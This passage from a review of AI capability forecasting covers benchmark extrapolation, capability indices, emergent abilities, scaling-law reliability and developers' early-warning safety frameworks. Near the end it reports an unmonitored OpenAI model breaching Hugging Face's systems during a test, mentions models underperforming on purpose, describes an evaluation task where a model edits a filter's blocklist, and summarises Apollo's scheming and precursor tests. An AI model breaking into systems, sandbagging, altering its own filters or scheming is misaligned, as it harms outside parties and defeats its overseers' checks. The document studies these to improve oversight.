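It compared six methods, which started from either training compute or release date. For each starting point, one method predicted the benchmark score directly, and two first predicted a general measure of ability. One of those measures was the first principal component of benchmark scores. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Elo ratings come from chess and depend only on who beats whom. The expected chance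 that model 1 beats model 2 is

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where R₁ and R₂ are their ratings, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Apollo backtested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard and chose one that predicts Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. This method needs no information about compute, which leading developers often keep secret. But the leaderboard mainly tests how models answer questions and follow instructions, so the backtest couldn't show that the method would work for agents.

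The forecasts themselves were for agents, on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, mostly bugs, that the agent must fix. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. Apollo made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning how much work people have put into the prompts, tools and surrounding software that help a model perform. Its SWE-bench forecasts can now be compared with results:

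| Type of agent | Forecast from February 2025 | Score since reached |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% at the start of 2026 | 76.8% in February 2026 |
| Low elicitation | 90% in January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 |
| State of the art | 87% at the start of 2026 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 |
| State of the art | 90% around March 2026 | 93.9% by April 2026 |

The closest match for low elicitation in early 2026 is a leaderboard that gives every model the same basic command-line tools. Claude Opus 4.5 led it with 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored the 97.0%, also with a simple agent program, on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. For the state of the art, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 80.9% as the best score of 2025, and insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified 2026 04* (2026) lists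 Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%.

The state-of-the-art forecast was fairly good. It was 6 points too high at the start of 2026, and models passed 90% at about the predicted time. The low-elicitation forecast was about 23 points too low in early 2026 and put the 90% mark well over a year too late. Apollo had expected a gap of 33 points between ordinary and highly optimised agents, but the gap turned out to be about 4, probably because the models had learned to do much of what elaborate agent software used to do for them. Apollo had warned that its method ignored recent advances in using more computation per answer, and some of the team already thought the estimates were too conservative.

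These comparisons are rough because a score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on this benchmark because of concerns that the problems have leaked into training data. The highest scores may therefore overstate what models can do on new problems.

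Human forecasters made similar mistakes on SWE-bench. In a survey of 413 people, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, slightly further from the outcome than Apollo's. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of future AI development, predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The survey's forecast was more accurate on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The median forecast was 1.1 and the best result was 1.13, up from 0.60 when the survey began. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that progress on Cybench, where the best score had started at 35%, was faster than the combined forecast. Forecasters therefore overestimated progress in software engineering that year but underestimated it in cybersecurity, and underestimates are more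 worrying for anyone relying on forecasts for safety.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* points out, so forecasts over longer periods need a capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model doesn't need scores on all of them. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 link the results on benchmarks 1 and 3. A long chain of such overlaps can link an early chatbot to a current model even when they share no benchmark.

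The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4.

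| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability well, but it is informative over a narrower range.

Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from the scores alone. Because the formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models' values are relative to these two.

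In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best value. Epoch reports the average as each AI model's index value, with a 90% interval around it. The fit also allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others, and it includes only AI models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Since each plausible solution contains values for all the AI models together, Epoch can compare two of them directly by checking how often one scores higher than the other. This is useful for forecasting because a small rise in the index may be just noise.

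A single number can still hide differences between abilities, even in the Bayesian version. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It estimates that models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The split isn't entirely stable, because four of the ten runs settled on a different solution that shifted some dates by months or years. Still, a forecaster interested in cyberattacks might do better to follow the agentic axis than the overall index.

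### What a release date stands for

The index makes no assumptions about dates or compute. A forecaster adds those by drawing a trend line, and the choice between them matters a great deal. A simplified version of the equation for capabilities shows why:

capability ≈ θ × (log C + log G) + ν

C is again training compute, and G is the total compute-equivalent gain from better methods developers have adopted since some starting date. A forecast from small runs increases C but holds G fixed, so it assumes no new methods. A forecast from release dates extends the past growth of both C and G, so it assumes that new methods will keep arriving at the usual rate and that budgets will keep growing.

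Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute grows fourfold each year and better methods add the equivalent of another threefold increase. Over two years, a forecast based on compute would treat the future model as having 16 times as much compute as today's, while a forecast based on dates would also include the ninefold gain from methods and treat it as having the equivalent of 144 times as much. The date-based forecast will be too high if research stalls, and both will be too low if a single discovery is worth a factor of 50.

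Date-based forecasts can therefore remain accurate after a change in training recipe if the change matters about as much as those in the past data. This also applies to METR's time horizon plotted against release dates, and to the trend in Epoch's index, which has already sped up once. Plotting released models against their compute captures only part of the effect of better methods. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains from methods appear in the plot as gains from compute.

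How much the arrival of new methods matters seems to depend on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of post-trained open models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and called the resulting curve a capability boundary. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked whether about 2% of the next period's models exceeded it.

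On four of six benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and general reasoning, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. On hard maths problems, too many of the newer models exceeded the boundary, which kept rising. Developers were evidently getting more mathematical ability from the same pretraining compute, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low.

The stable results are weaker evidence than they might appear. Each check looked only about three months ahead and covered amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached. The boundary's average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 percentage points, compared with only 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also note that a new architecture or a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute. They would detect this when too many new models exceeded the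 old boundary, and would then have to fit a new one.

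## The case that many capabilities are unpredictable even within one recipe

Most successful forecasts so far have been of pretraining loss, or of standard benchmarks on which scores rise steadily with scale. Sceptics argue that these are the easy cases. Loss may fall smoothly as a developer scales up a fixed recipe, but a particular ability can stay absent over several orders of magnitude of compute and then appear. It can also get worse or follow no trend. A forecast could therefore fail even if the architecture and training method stay the same.

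### Emergence and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and concludes that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. On a test of short sums and multiplications, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP.

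Experts could also misjudge why scores stayed flat as models grew. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM models, which had the same basic design, later rose well above chance as training compute increased from 3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

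Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ pⁿ

If a model has a 0.5 probability of getting each token right, its accuracy on ten-token answers is about 0.1%. At a probability of 0.8 its accuracy is 11%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump in accuracy. A small test exaggerates the effect, because the weakest of these models would score exactly zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten.

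The independence assumption is false in practice, but the explanation passed several tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by counting the wrong tokens, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced "emergence" in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

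This gave forecasters something smooth to extrapolate, but a small error in p can still produce a large error in the forecast score. If an answer has 100 tokens, a p of 0.98 gives an accuracy of 13% and a p of 0.99 gives 37%. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six emergent tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat, and that they couldn't predict from this when accuracy would rise sharply. The strict metric is often the one people care about, since a program with one wrong line may not run.

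### Why wrong answers matter in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to choose one option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a score is calculated. The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. The evaluator then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, which is either right or wrong.

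Researchers ran five model families on a dozen benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the result at each step of scoring tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, the benchmark in Meta's Llama 3 forecast, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the probabilities were rescaled over the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

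The link weakens because the score also depends on how the model divides its remaining probability among the wrong answers. In this invented example, two models give the correct option the same probability:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.66 |
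| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The Brier score adds up the squared errors of all four probabilities. It changes smoothly, and it was one of the metrics under which emergence disappeared in the 2023 study. But it too depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the correlation with compute.

More compute usually raised the probabilities of both the correct option and the wrong ones, perhaps because larger models get better at recognising plausible answers. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately, but they don't know whether such forecasts would be accurate.

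A forecast for a whole benchmark can be good even if the correlation on individual questions is weak. One argument against relying on such forecasts is that shifts among wrong answers needn't cancel out in the average. Still, two-step forecasts have been close on some multiple-choice benchmarks, though not on others. These shifts explain why forecasts can fail, but we can't tell from them how often that will happen.

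### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to count the failures. They re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, and asked whether each task fitted

score = a × exp(c × L) + b

where L is the loss on held-out text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

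The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. Some scores got worse as loss improved (inverse scaling), and others changed direction (nonmonotonic scaling). Some improved overall but with too much scatter for a useful forecast, while others had no visible trend. In the last group, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, scores barely moved and then rose steeply.

Even the choice of held-out text could change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection of text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the held-out text came from C4, but the C4 models did better when it was computer code. This is probably because C4 contains very little code, so a C4 model must be quite capable to reach a given loss on code. On HellaSwag, which asks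 for the most sensible ending to a passage, the two groups followed the same curve with one held-out text and separate curves with the other. These reversals are a serious problem for a developer comparing datasets, but a smaller one for a developer that only scales up on the same data.

The trends also depended on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, and three showed different trends in the two studies. CommonsenseQA went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a trend in the first study but none in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed.

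The BoolQ result also shows why 39% is not a general success rate. A task can look trendless because nobody has tested it on a wide enough range of models. Lourie and colleagues relied on standard benchmarks and existing models, many of them small (those from the second study had at most 1 billion parameters). They also counted steep S-shaped rises as irregular, although two-step forecasts routinely use S-shaped curves. The direct law from Krajewski and colleagues also allows for such rises, and it worked fairly well on 12 widely used benchmarks, though only over a short range of compute.

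Poor tuning may explain some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and two colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, such as different learning rates. When they kept the best of 4 settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 settings a rough law appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. About 8% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The experiment measured pretraining loss, so it doesn't show how many of the 28 irregular tasks would become regular with better tuning. The researchers still expect some downstream tasks to be irregular whatever the metric.

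Another remedy is to average over tasks. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in the average over dozens of benchmarks than in individual ones. Lourie and colleagues later found much irregularity in the same models. These findings are compatible because the average of many abilities can rise smoothly even if they appear suddenly, as long as they do so at different scales. A forecaster could then predict the average correctly without being able to tell which ability will appear next.

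### Trends that bend or reverse

Inverse scaling, in which larger language models do worse on a task than smaller ones, is common enough that researchers held a contest to find examples. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, offered prizes of up to $100,000. Hindsight Neglect, the task on which GPT-4 reversed a declining trend, came from this contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports similar reversals on other prize tasks once the models were large enough, though four tasks kept getting worse under the standard test. Even on many of the tasks that reversed, the largest model did only about as well as the smallest.

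Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (*Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, 2022) proposed a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends, so that one curve can describe trends like these. But describing a bend is much easier than predicting it. In one experiment on four-digit addition, progress became much steeper at about 415 training examples, and the formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, it needed data from very close to the bend to predict past it. If a sharp bend lies well beyond the largest run, Caballero and colleagues know of no way to extrapolate past it, and repeating the small runs wouldn't help.

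Allowing for a bend can also make forecasts worse when there isn't one. Krajewski and colleagues tested a law with one bend on their 12 benchmarks. Its average error was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for their simpler law, although it did better on about half of the benchmarks.

Testing a forecasting method only on models similar to those it was trained on can be misleading, as a study of BIG-Bench shows. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) gathered 56,143 results from six model families and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain.

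| Results withheld from the predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| A random selection | Over 0.95 |
| Some tasks for some model families | 0.86 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 |

When a random selection of results was withheld, the predictor did almost as well on emergent tasks (0.94) as on the rest (0.95). It had usually seen a neighbouring result, such as the same model on the same task with a different number of examples. Predicting a larger model's results was much harder, with a typical error of about 27 points out of 100 for PaLM. That error probably overstates the difficulty, because neural networks often extrapolate poorly and the predictor had seen only two smaller PaLM models. Still, a developer planning a larger model needs this kind of forecast.

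### Revealing an ability early

If small models fail a test completely, a forecaster can try to bring the ability out of them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by training existing models further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved the starting point further. The researchers described this with

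accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is pretraining loss, and E is the loss at which the ability begins to appear. Accuracy stays at its floor, B, until L falls below E, and then rises with slope A. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants that describe how E shifts with D. To predict when a model will succeed without fine-tuning, the forecaster sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

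Snell and colleagues fitted this to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss. That margin is fairly wide, since Gopher and Chinchilla differed by only about 0.03 in fitted loss. The method could forecast up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about 2 times on the other two benchmarks. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this is far short of the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve.

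They also tried APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored under 0.2%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a much larger model trained on Llama 2's data.

Hinted scaling laws have since made predictions much further ahead. But for their main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues left out any combination of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero. Their low median error therefore doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that then fails to appear. Both methods also require someone to think of the ability and write a test for it first.

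### Jumps that remain, and the role of chance

Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark. Results began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain point, whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks with sharp jumps even with metrics that give partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

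Chance may explain part of this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the 200 or so runs split into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed.

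As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a smooth trend or a sudden leap, depending on the random seeds. The clusters of failed and successful runs remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so strict scoring didn't cause them. There was also a real threshold in depth. Models with a single layer never learned the general method, however wide they were, while some runs with three-layer models suddenly did very well.

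The same split appeared in language models. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised part of the final layers and trained them again on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some of the smaller models never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The larger models learned the format every time. The split did not appear in training loss, so a forecaster watching only the loss would not have seen that the models differed.

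These were toy models or partly randomised ones, because training a large model from scratch dozens of times would cost too much. Nobody knows how often frontier models differ in this way, and the Qwen result suggests that the variation fades once a model is well past the threshold. Near the threshold, a forecaster could justify only a probability that the ability will appear. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting that probability separately from the performance of a successful run, which would mean repeating the small runs with many seeds.

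## The case for using forecasts as early warning of dangerous capabilities

A rough forecast may be enough for safety purposes. A developer only needs to know whether its next model could become dangerous before the next round of testing, not exactly how well it will do on a hacking test. If the developer tests often and acts well before a model reaches the dangerous level, its forecasts can be wrong by a fair amount without causing harm. Leading AI companies rely on this argument in their safety frameworks, documents that describe the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model comes close to having them.

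Early warning also requires much less extrapolation than OpenAI's thousandfold forecast for GPT-4. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase in compute only has to forecast what a model will be able to do with four times the compute. Over similar distances, the direct law from Krajewski and colleagues had an average error of 2 points. The fine-tuning method from Snell and colleagues could predict abilities that had not appeared yet, two to four times ahead in compute.

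### How large the margin has to be

Anthropic built its first safety policy, in September 2023, around effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the total compute-equivalent gain from better methods. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the warning threshold at a capability level that models would reach with about a sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous.

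These two numbers have to fit together. If I is the growth in effective compute between tests and M is the safety margin, the developer needs

M ≥ I × U

where U is the factor by which it may have misjudged how close the model is to the dangerous level. Suppose a model falls just short of the alarm in one test. By the next test, effective compute has grown fourfold, and the sixfold margin leaves the model a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. U can therefore be no more than 1.5. That is a small allowance, because a better prompt, a new tool or some cheap fine-tuning could use it up, and the developer also needs time to build safeguards after the alarm.

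### What became of the effective-compute trigger

Other companies adopted similar triggers. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

A trigger of this kind works only if the developer can measure effective compute. Anthropic proposed tracking measures such as pretraining loss, which made sense while most new ability came from pretraining. Developers then began to get large gains from RL, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. OpenAI explained in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning could now produce new capabilities with less training than before. As a result, it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

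The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger and added another for every six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The third version uses a regular schedule instead. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

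Anthropic's policy still uses a version of effective compute to measure acceleration. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Models can cross it if AI capabilities start to improve at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in one year, as much as in two normal years.

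The same figures expose a weakness of testing by the calendar:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 81 times | 3 times | 9 times |

At the faster rate, six months of progress would exceed the old sixfold margin. A compute trigger would automatically make the tests happen sooner, but only if the developer's measure of effective compute included that progress.

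### What developers have to do now

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry therefore call for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than a pass on a fixed test. Anthropic has also changed how it would respond to a warning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises delays only in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, but an early warning is still less useful if nobody has to act on it.

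According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal obligations in California and the EU, OpenAI has left a margin for doubt by treating models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts may bring out more. Before deployment, it runs quick tests with preset alarm levels, then weighs the results along with slower checks, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

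OpenAI has begun to apply similar scrutiny during training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. OpenAI aspired to make these documents safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

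Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The company runs early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is getting close to one. It also applies safeguards before a model reaches one of these critical levels, which is another way of keeping a margin (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added another set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

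The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most explicit duty to forecast. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they have to justify the estimate and state their assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart have urged for dangerous-capability tests in general.

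Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, training compute or the stage of development. They must also keep a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model and for tests that fail to bring out its full ability. Under the Code, they decide how large this margin should be. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist has urged laboratories to agree on safety limits, with perplexity as the common measure.

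### Two OpenAI models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a margin worked for one OpenAI model and failed for another. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was slowing work on its upcoming Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

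The caution proved justified. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, further evaluations led the company to conclude that Astra does meet the critical threshold. OpenAI gained more than three weeks by acting before it was certain. But the warning came from evidence about a model that already existed, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone could have forecast Astra's abilities before training.

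During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. A safety margin does not help if the developer thinks a model is too weak to need monitoring.

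OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for RL on its most capable models. The system checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the compute required. The company is also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. Wider safety margins are possible, but they cost money and slow development.

### Why dangerous tasks are harder to forecast than benchmarks

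Dangerous-capability evaluations usually have far fewer items than standard benchmarks, because each item may require a realistic computer network or weeks of work by specialists. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, while Cybench has 40 tasks. For a model that gets half the items right, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.4 percentage points on a test the size of MMLU and about 8 points on one the size of Cybench. Scores this noisy can make a fitted trend very uncertain.

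Small models also tend to score zero on these tasks, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. A zero doesn't prove the ability is absent. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each of 20 tasks and tries each one once, it has a 36% chance of failing them all. Giving models hints might still give forecasters something to measure, if hints turn out to work for dangerous tasks.

A cyberattack takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin it, so steady progress on single steps can look like a sudden jump in overall success. The same happens when a long answer earns a mark only if every token is right. If an attack has 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of finishing from 12% to 82%. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, so these figures understate their chances, but a forecaster would also have to predict how well they recover.

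The result also depends on tools and software that may not exist when the forecaster makes the prediction. Apollo's forecast for simple software agents was about 23 points too low within a year. An error that large in a forecast of hacking ability could easily exceed the developer's margin. A model might also underperform on purpose. If OpenAI can't overcome this, its 2025 framework suggests using a conservative upper bound on what the model could do.

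Even a perfect forecast of a model's test score would not show whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns whether a model can meaningfully help people with only basic training, which depends on what those people can do with it. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, access to the model improved participants' weapons-planning scores by a factor of 2.53. This was below the factor of 5 that Anthropic had set as the danger level, but other results were mixed, and the company could not clearly rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

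### Forecasting the dates

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt by Google DeepMind to forecast dangerous capabilities directly. The team tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to set up copies of itself and obtain the resources to run them. Self-reasoning is its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, and to change either when a task requires it.

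The models showed no strong dangerous capabilities but did show some early signs of them. Phuong and colleagues also asked professional forecasters when future models would do well on the tests. Their median forecasts ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

Progress in cybersecurity has been at least as fast as that range suggests. The 2024 tests were largely hacking exercises with a known solution, and by September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Self-reasoning seems to have come more slowly. In one of Google DeepMind's tasks, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks, so it must notice the block and remove the word from the filter's list. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports that, without hints, even very capable models often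 scored zero on this task. These comparisons are rough because OpenAI used different tests, but a single date for "dangerous AI" would have been misleading.

### Testing for an easier skill first

Evaluators often want a warning before any model has a dangerous ability. They can test for a precursor, a skill that the dangerous ability seems to require. Apollo checked how well this had worked for its own tests of scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with those of its developers or users.

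By May 2024 Apollo had designed precursor tests for self-reasoning, as in the task with the filter, and for keeping track of what someone else knows. In one test of the second skill, a model had to use a doctor's email to order items for a gender-reveal party without letting the parent find out the baby's sex beforehand. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints at each harder level. Apollo later ran all the precursor and scheming tests on 22 models, 100 times per model, to see whether the precursor scores would have predicted the scheming scores.

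Precursor scores predicted scheming scores only weakly. When Apollo fitted straight lines from one to the other, the R² values were low, though the easy versions of the precursor tests predicted somewhat better than the rest. Apollo also tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty, one for precursor scores and one for scheming scores, to find a precursor score that would reliably have given warning before models began to scheme. Some pairs missed few models, but these often set the scheming threshold so high that they were trivial. Many of the useful pairs would have missed models that schemed.

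The hard versions of the precursor tests either didn't help predict scheming or were misleading. Precursor scores should have risen before scheming scores, but on the hard tests they often didn't, so a warning based on them would have come too late. Apollo thinks these tests depended too much on a single unexpected insight, such as realising that something had altered the model's output.

Apollo also compared both sets of tests with a measure of general ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for scheming, and the second figure was not statistically significant. General ability therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores but about a sixth in scheming scores. This makes a capability index less useful for forecasting scheming, because such an index works best when a hard task draws on the same abilities as the easy ones.

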